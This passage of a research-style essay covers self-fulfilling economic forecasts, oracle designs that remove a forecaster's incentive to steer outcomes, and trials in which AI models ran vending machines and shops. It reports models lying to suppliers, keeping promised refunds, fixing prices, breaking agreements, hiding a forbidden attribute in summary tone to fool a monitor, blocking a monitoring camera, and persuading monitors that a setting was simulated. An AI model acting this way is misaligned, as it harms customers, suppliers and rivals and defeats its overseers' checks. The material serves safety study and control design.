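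Anthropic tested some monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the case of the malicious package because Mythos 5's arguments led them to treat the setting as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a live classifier that blocks an agent when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. That classifier probably would not have stopped the false tip, since Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be on the internet and wasn't trying to escape.

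Disconnecting the agents is a sound precaution for a test, where the flag is on a simulated network and the tools can be downloaded beforehand. A company that wants an agent to order supplies or answer customers can't disconnect it, because the agent has to send some messages and fill in some forms. Someone then has to decide which messages and forms to allow.

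## Economic forecasting: predictions that change what they predict

A forecasting AI only has to send a number. This nearly avoids the problem of which messages to allow when the AI forecasts the weather, but not when it forecasts the economy. A forecast of rain changes who carries an umbrella but not whether it rains, whereas people's reactions to an economic forecast are part of the economy. If a central bank announces that prices will rise by 4% next year, unions may ask for 4% more pay and shops may plan for higher costs, so the announcement helps cause the inflation it predicted.

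### Forecasts that survive publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Two papers from 1954 replied that a public forecast can still come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote one about markets, and Herbert Simon wrote the other about election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both rest on the same idea. If P is the published prediction and p is what then happens, people's reactions amount to a function

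p = R(P),

and the prediction comes true if R(P) = P.

Suppose farmers plant more potatoes when they read that the price will be high, so that the price at harvest is 6 − 0.5P, where P is the forecast price. A forecast of 6 leads to a price of 3, and a forecast of 3 leads to a price of 4.5. But a forecast of 4 leads to a price of 4.

A forecast that stays correct after it is announced exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If a pollster predicts a candidate's vote share, for example, the result can't be below an announced 0% or above an announced 100%, so at some announced figure in that range the two must be equal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

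Jumps can spoil this. Suppose a candidate gets 47% of the vote if the poll puts them ahead, because their supporters stay at home, and 53% otherwise. Then no published figure comes true. If voters instead prefer to join the winning side, the candidate gets 53% when the poll puts them ahead and 47% otherwise, so either figure comes true if published. A pollster who cares only about being right could publish either one, and that choice would decide the election.

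Even without jumps, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must, as Palacio-Vera points out, know the whole function R, including how far people believe the forecast. If only half the potato farmers believe it and the rest expect last year's price of 6, the price becomes 4.5 − 0.25P and the correct forecast falls from 4 to 3.6. So the forecaster needs a human model, though here it is a single number that a survey could supply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found the more basic problem that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

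*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) requires the forecaster to know less than earlier work did, but guarantees a weaker kind of accuracy. It proves that a forecaster can learn to be right on average by publishing forecasts and watching what happens, even if small changes in the forecast can make the outcome jump. The forecaster may have to randomise. In the election that no poll could predict, a pollster could announce slightly over 50% half the time and slightly under 50% the other half. The forecasts and the results would then both average about 50%, though each forecast would be off by about three points.

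### A relation that failed when governments used it

Forecasters usually learn how an economy works from past data, but people may have reacted differently in the past. Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*. The models described how people had behaved under earlier policies. People choose their behaviour partly by what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships the models rely on.

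The standard example is the Phillips curve, a tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. It looked as if a government could buy lower unemployment with higher inflation. Suppose the true relation is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with both rates in per cent, and that people have long expected inflation of 2%. The data will then show 6% unemployment in years with 2% inflation and 4% unemployment in years with 6% inflation. A government that relies on this and holds inflation at 6% gets its lower unemployment for a while. Once workers and firms expect 6%, unemployment returns to 6%, and getting it back down to 4% would take inflation of 10%. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

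The evidence on how quickly this happens is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that wage equations shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed, most of all when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard (1984) found that the Federal Reserve's change of policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, though the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change. Keynesian economists also thought that the troubles of the 1970s mostly had other causes.

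The critique therefore counts more against long plans than short ones, and more in bond markets than in wage bargaining. Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that must handle interventions applies here too, because an economic planner's own advice is an intervention.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts, a definition from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

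θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. In the simplest case, θ is just the published forecast. A forecast can then be best in two senses. A *stable* forecast has the lowest error of any forecast on the data it produces, so nobody looking at those data would see a reason to change it. An *optimal* forecast has the lowest error when each forecast is judged on the data it would itself produce.

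The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, publish the new forecast, collect the new data and retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

ε measures how far the data move when the forecast moves by one unit. γ is the least that the slope of the error formula increases when the forecast rises by one unit, and β is the most that the slope can change when the forecast or the outcome changes by one unit. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition requires the data to move less than the forecast does.

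If ε is too large, retraining can fail even though a stable forecast exists. Suppose the potato farmers react three times as strongly as before, so that the price is 10 − 1.5P. A forecast of 4 still comes true. But a forecaster who starts at 3 sees a price of 5.5, announces 5.5 the next year and sees 1.75, then announces 1.75 and sees 7.375. Each forecast is further from 4 than the last. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the condition on ε or either of the theorem's assumptions about the error formula fails.

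### Announcing 3 when 4 would come true

Stable and optimal forecasts can differ because a forecaster can reduce its error in two ways, by describing the world better or by making the world easier to describe. Suppose that after a central bank announces an inflation forecast of θ per cent, inflation averages 2 + 0.5θ. Suppose also that high forecasts make people nervous, so that inflation varies more, with a variance of 0.5θ. The expected squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance:

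(2 + 0.5θ − θ)² + 0.5θ = (2 − 0.5θ)² + 0.5θ.

| Announced forecast | Average inflation | Average miss, squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

The self-consistent forecast of 4 is right on average and has an expected error of 2. A forecaster optimised for its score announces 3 instead. That forecast is half a point too low on average, but it calms people enough to reduce the expected error to 1.75.

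The forecaster steers the outcome through its answer alone. It sends one number, chosen to lower average inflation from 4% to 3.5% because that improves its score. It could find the best announcement by trial and error, without a model of unions or shops. Many people would welcome this lower inflation. But if the variance were 4 − 0.5θ, so that higher forecasts made inflation steadier, the best score would come from announcing 5, and average inflation would rise to 4.5%. The forecaster moves the economy towards whatever is predictable, which may or may not be good for anyone.

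Something similar happens with probabilities. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecaster says 50%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by one point. A forecast of about 72% would match the resulting chance, but the forecaster scores best by saying 75%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that this effect may explain why people are systematically overconfident, if confidence helps them succeed.

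Perdomo gives a more extreme case, in which the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. Forecasts that hover around 50% are almost perfectly calibrated but have the worst possible squared error, 0.25. If the event is a bank's collapse, forecasting certain failure makes failure 99% likely, and forecasting certain survival makes survival 99% likely. Both forecasts have an error of only 0.01, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

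Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to "steer" the data, and that the older goal of being right on average was too modest. That view is sensible for someone who predicts heart disease to prevent it, but alarming for someone trying to confine a planner, because asking for accuracy can amount to asking for influence. In mathematics the score depended only on the question and the answer, but a forecast's score also depends on what people do after reading it, so the scoring boundary fails even though the action boundary is as tight as possible.

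Forecasts with small effects give little room for this. For suitable error formulas, Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between any stable forecast and any optimal one is at most

2Lε / γ,

where L is how fast the error can change with the outcome. Most forecasters have few readers, so their ε is close to zero. There is also an old economic argument that public forecasts should have no substantial effect. If people already make good use of the available information, a forecast tells them nothing new unless it rests on inside information. But a forecaster much better than everyone else would be in nearly the same position as one with inside information. The argument therefore offers least reassurance about the most capable forecasters, which are also the ones people would be most inclined to follow.

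### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

One remedy is to cut the link between the readers and the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system that only answers questions an *oracle*, and assume the worst about it, namely that some possible answer would persuade people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* gives its answer and then, with a small probability, an "erasure" hides that answer from everybody. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

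R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true value F. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the oracle can't gain by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram in which the actual state of the world has no path to the score.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction, so the prediction can be wrong when people do hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the figure predicted. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. In the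 inflation example, if silence has the same effect as a forecast of 0, the counterfactual oracle announces 2 and inflation then averages 3.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it works well as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. A regulator, for example, needs to know that a bank would fail if nobody read the forecast. This kind of forecast is less useful to a pension fund that wants to know what inflation will actually be.

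There are practical difficulties too. If an institution publishes four forecasts a year and hides 1% of them, the oracle gets one scored round every 25 years. It can answer many questions in that round, but they all concern the same few months. Hiding more forecasts would speed up the learning but leave people without advice more often. Nobody must ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people have read the second one's answer. An oracle can say whether a medical treatment works only if people would test the treatment after an erasure. And if a central bank suddenly published no forecast, the silence might alarm investors, and the oracle would then learn to predict how markets behave when investors are alarmed.

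*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. No real forecasts are erased, but the forecasts are then only as good as the AI's model of a world that nobody observes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that may only choose from a short list of safe answers. This restriction protects people from a persuasive essay, but not from the kind of steering in the inflation example, where the answer was already a single number. They acknowledge that predicting a rise in a share's price can make investors buy it. They write that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

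### Ignoring one's own influence

Another remedy changes the training instead of the audience. When the training program works out how to improve a forecast, it treats the outcome as a fixed number, even though the forecast helped to produce it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that such training leads to self-consistent forecasts. Retraining on each round of data works in the same way. In the inflation example, the forecast goes from 0 to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and on towards 4. It moves past 3, the forecast with the best score, because a forecast of 3 leads to average inflation of 3.5.

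The forecasts are honest, but they are less accurate than they could be, with an expected error of 2 instead of 1.75. A company that sells forecasts might not accept that for long. The method also doesn't determine which forecast to publish when several would come true. In the election where voters join the winning side, training that starts above 50% ends at 53% and training that starts below ends at 47%, so the starting point determines the winner even though nobody intended to choose one. Palacio-Vera finds that this situation arises when nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. If most people do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road where they expect a traffic jam, there tends to be only one steady outcome, and so only one forecast that would come true.

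Bengio's Scientist AI, which has no goals and only estimates probabilities, takes a third approach. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything. A second copy could check whether publishing a prediction would influence the world unacceptably, for example by swinging an election, and withhold the prediction if so. Scientist AI's training objective wouldn't depend on what happens in the real world afterwards and would have a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the right probabilities rather than to better ways of influencing people.

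This would remove the incentive if it worked as planned, but the predictions would have the same defect as the counterfactual oracle's. The more people consulted the AI, the less the real world would resemble the one it described. Withholding predictions could also reveal information. If the checker blocked only election forecasts that would change the result, voters might guess why there was no forecast.

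One possible response is to have the AI predict what would follow from each announcement and let people choose one. Scientist AI would predict that announcing 3 leads to 3.5 on average and announcing 4 leads to 4, and the central bank would decide which it wanted. This leaves the steering to people, who do some of it anyway whenever they publish a forecast. It is less suitable for an AI that is scored on outcomes, because only the prediction for the announcement the bank actually makes can be checked. Such an AI could exaggerate the dangers of every option except the most predictable one, and if the bank then chose that option, the exaggerations would go undetected.

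### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

These worries matter more now that people have good reasons to listen to AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test with 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events. On a sample of 200 questions, "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, clearly beat the best language model of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points. A Brier score is a squared error, so lower is better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09.

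In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off political events. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from economic and other statistics.

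Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems are competing against an extrapolation. The criticism is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for the autumn. But tournaments with current human opponents give similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest.

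The systems draw on information from many domains. ForecastBench's statistical questions use data on armed conflicts, economic indicators, share prices and Wikipedia. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards anything old or irrelevant, and has several models make forecasts that another model combines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that this kind of software is equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. Such software would be of little use to a planner restricted to economic information, because next month's oil price may depend on a war.

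Much of the information is also other people's opinion. For market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had clearly beaten it. A forecaster can therefore do very well by copying the price. If traders start to copy the AI systems, the price will partly reflect the systems' own earlier forecasts, and agreement between the price and their forecasts will be weaker evidence that either is right.

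How developers test a forecaster also affects whether it could learn to steer. Questions about the past give it no chance to, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened, but the correct answers can leak into the test. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that slightly outperformed the superforecasters on past questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111, although 1.65% of its search results showed signs of leakage. Questions about the future avoid leakage, but the forecast can affect the outcome. A single bot on a leaderboard currently has hardly any influence over share prices. A bank that trained its own forecaster on live results, and whose clients traded on the forecasts, would be closer to the inflation example.

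Accuracy scores can't show whether a forecaster moves the market towards its predictions or merely foresees where the market will go. The bank could use Armstrong's erasures to find out, by withholding a random tenth of its forecasts, keeping a private record of them, and comparing how often the published and unpublished ones came true.

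## Running a shop for months: what a longer horizon brings in

An AI that runs a shop may only have to maximize the money in its account, a goal as simple as a forecaster's. But to do that, it has to order goods, set prices and deal with people. Since 2025, AI models have run simulated and real shops for periods of a few weeks to a year. These trials show fairly concretely who starts to matter to a planner as its horizon grows.

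### A vending machine that sells to a formula

The best-known test comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day. The model could search the web, send emails, check its balance and stock, and keep notes. A second AI stood in for the person who fills the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which took the longest-running model through 222 simulated days. The score was the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

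When the model addressed an email to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o wrote the reply using facts about the company from the web. The simulation of customers was simpler. For each product, GPT-4o chose a usual price, a usual number of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall when the price rises. If a drink usually costs $2, sells ten a day and has an elasticity of 1.5, raising the price by 20% cuts sales by 30%, to seven a day. The program also adjusted sales for the weather, the day, the month and the variety on offer. To do well, the planner needed only a few numbers to model people, much like the chip designer that had to know which programs people run.

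Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while one person who tried the task for five hours ended with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. Models often assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, tried to restock, and got an error. A person would have checked again that afternoon, but Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier who had delivered the goods one second to pay it $30,926.50.

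A long run gave the models more time to make a mistake and then involve outsiders because of it. These included the FBI, which nobody would have listed among the things that affect a vending machine's profits. Similarly, Mythos 5 later involved a maintainer who had nothing to do with its test. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns, since several models kept selling for weeks after their memory was full.

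Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The scores below for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The score for Claude Opus 5 comes from TechFeed and was a record when Andon Labs published it in July 2026.

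| Who ran the machine | Version | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one attempt | Original | $844 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | $2,218 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Vending-Bench 2 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vending-Bench 2 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Vending-Bench 2 | $11,182 |
| A strong human strategy (Andon Labs' estimate) | Vending-Bench 2 | about $63,000 |

The two versions differ too much to compare directly, but the progress within the second is clear. Models still have clear room to improve, since Opus 5 made less than a fifth of what Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could.

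### A fridge in an office lunchroom

Real customers were harder to deal with than demand simulated with a price elasticity. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, spent about a month selling goods from a small fridge and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. It was told to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and to keep its balance above zero. It chose the goods, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius that they were doing so.

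The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One customer questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of the shop's customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told people to pay into an account it had made up.

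Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Claudius still had to ask a person before it bought anything.

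Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, who was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the two agents shared weaknesses because they ran on the same model. That is a reason to doubt that one copy of a planner can keep another within its boundaries.

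The shop also ran into legal problems during these months. An engineer proposed setting a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. In both cases, the agents were pursuing a small shop's ordinary goals and had not realised that those goals raised legal questions.

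By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* manipulated Claudius into giving away the entire stock of the machine in their newsroom.

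### A lease, two employees and 120 eggs

In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, at $7,500 a month, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Rent alone would use up that money in just over 13 months. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day on matters such as suppliers, prices and staff schedules, and asks a board of people when it gets stuck.

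Luna hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is formally their employer and guarantees their pay. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna decided in August to dismiss that worker. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and someone had to remind it. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). In September the shop was losing money and had few customers.

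Another agent, Mona, got a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. But Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When it suggested using the high-speed oven, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona could evidently conduct interviews but depended on the staff to know what was in the kitchen.

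### Fixed prices and unpaid refunds

People mostly took advantage of the AI in the real shops, but in the 2026 simulations the AI often took advantage of others. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (quoted in Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*), and this instruction affected its behaviour. Opus 4.6 falsely assured a supplier of its loyalty. It also promised a customer a $3.50 refund but, Inc. reports, reconsidered and kept the money.

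Vending-Bench also has an Arena, in which several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a fixed price of $3 for water there and directed its rivals to expensive suppliers.

More capable models didn't always behave worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that it scored lower than they did. Claude Fable 5 then returned to the earlier behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier and planned to supply a rival's goods, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose fixing prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other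 business simulations.

Opus 5 reached its record balance while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest deception rate of its recent models. In a separate Arena round on 24 July, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 made about $3,200.

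Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price in that round and soon undercut it. Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 didn't win, but one round is too little to show whether breaking agreements helps.

### One sale, one month and one year

The goal in all these shops was to make money, but the people who could affect it depended on how long the shop ran.

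| Horizon | Who affects the result | What the planner could gain from them |
|---|---|---|
| One sale | The customer | A higher price |
| One month | Also suppliers, regular customers and whoever restocks the shelves | Cheaper goods and repeat orders |
| One year | Also rivals, employees, the landlord, courts and regulators | Fixed prices, cheap labour and lenient treatment |

The trials differ in more than length, so they can't separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effects of better tools or new competitors. A hypothetical example can isolate the horizon. Suppose a price agreement with a rival costs a shop $30 in lost sales while the two learn to trust each other, then earns it $5 a week. Over four weeks the agreement loses $10, so a planner with that horizon has no reason to propose it. Over a year it gains $230. Fable 5's plan to make a rival dependent on it likewise makes sense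 only for a planner that expects to stay in business for some time.

A longer horizon also gives a planner reasons to behave well. Suppose refusing a $3.50 refund carries a 20% risk of losing a customer who brings in $1 of profit a week. The expected loss is 80 cents over four weeks but $10.40 over a year, so a planner looking a year ahead does better to give the refund. This incentive exists only if customers remember how the shop treated them. The sales formula in the original Vending-Bench had no term for that, and if the successor used the same formula, Opus 4.6 lost nothing by keeping the $3.50.

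The footprint grows in jumps, as it does in the model of Simon's building. Luna's landlord hardly matters to a plan for next month, but could determine whether a four-year plan succeeds, because the lease runs out after three years. A planner can also only influence people it can reach. An agent with an email account and two competitors could try to form a cartel on its first day, which an agent alone with a vending machine couldn't do even in a year.

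Shopkeeping is therefore one of the fields where the danger claim looks strongest. A manager who can work out the lowest price a supplier will accept, or what a rival fears, can use that knowledge honestly or dishonestly. It is hard to see how anyone could train a model to use it in only one of these ways by withholding information.

### What a simulated year can show

A simulation lets researchers run the same year many times, read every email and compare models without cheating real customers. It is good evidence of what a model will do when misconduct is profitable and nobody intervenes, but much weaker evidence of how often the model would do the same in a real shop, where price-fixing can lead to prosecution. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and it may have treated it as a game. The replays with Mythos 5 are a reason not to rely on that explanation,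 because that model behaved almost the same when it had evidence that its target was real.

Simulations also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of, such as onion futures. In an interview with Latent Space, Andon Labs' founders discussed why real people are "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning unlike anything the agents have met before. The evidence from real shops is limited too. Claudius formed no cartel, but it had no rival shopkeeper to form one with and ran on older models.

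A final balance doesn't show how a model earned it either. An owner who saw only Opus 5's $11,182 could easily conclude that the model was good at choosing snacks. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the same point about long tests in general and describes newer ones that trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Rewarding the step instead of the year

One remedy is to shorten the horizon. A planner that cared only about today's takings would have no use for a dependent rival. But it would also never restock, because an order costs money today and brings in sales next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way around this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They train the planner to look only a short way ahead and rely on an overseer to judge which actions will be useful later.

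In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits the action at step *i* with the reward at that step and all later ones,

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA credits it only with

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to.

In its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull for $117. If only that day's money counted, the order would score −117. An overseer who expects the cans to sell for $180 would add 180, so the order's score under MONA would be 63. An email proposing a cartel costs no money the day it is sent. Under ordinary training, its score would include all the extra profit that followed, but under MONA its score is only the overseer's rating of the email.

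Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on made-up loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised an application and was told to leave out the applicant's nationality. A second model read the summary and deducted up to one point if it mentioned or hinted at nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the application based only on its own summary, and earned a point if its decision matched the answer on file. The researchers had set those answers so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English one did. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time.

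With ordinary training, the model's decisions became more accurate than they could have been without using nationality, yet the average deduction stayed below 0.002 points. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and it could then reject applicants whose summaries were negative. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money left over.

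The model trained with MONA got the same rewards at each step, but its summaries earned no credit for the decisions that followed. It did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. The deductions for mentioning nationality contributed little to either result. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded these mentions instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality.

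MONA gives up some performance in return. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. An agent trained this way to run a shop would miss any strategy, however honest, whose merits its overseer couldn't recognize. Developers can compromise by training on outcomes a few steps ahead. In a small simulated world where an agent pushed boxes into a hole, this helped when the overseer's judgement was poor, but it also made the agent more likely to cheat by blocking the camera monitoring it.

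MONA doesn't prevent cheating that fits into a single step. Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote in a single message, and an overseer who hadn't seen the real quotes might have approved of it as good bargaining. The agent also still has an incentive to impress the overseer. And MONA only changes what training rewards, so a model could still pursue a long plan because its instructions ask for one, as Andon Labs' instructions did.

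The overseer must also avoid judging by results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the agent went back to hiding the nationality. A shop owner who rated each email by the month's profits would have the same problem. The owner has to judge from their own knowledge of suppliers, customers and the law, so an owner who had never heard of the Onion Futures Act would have approved the onion contract.
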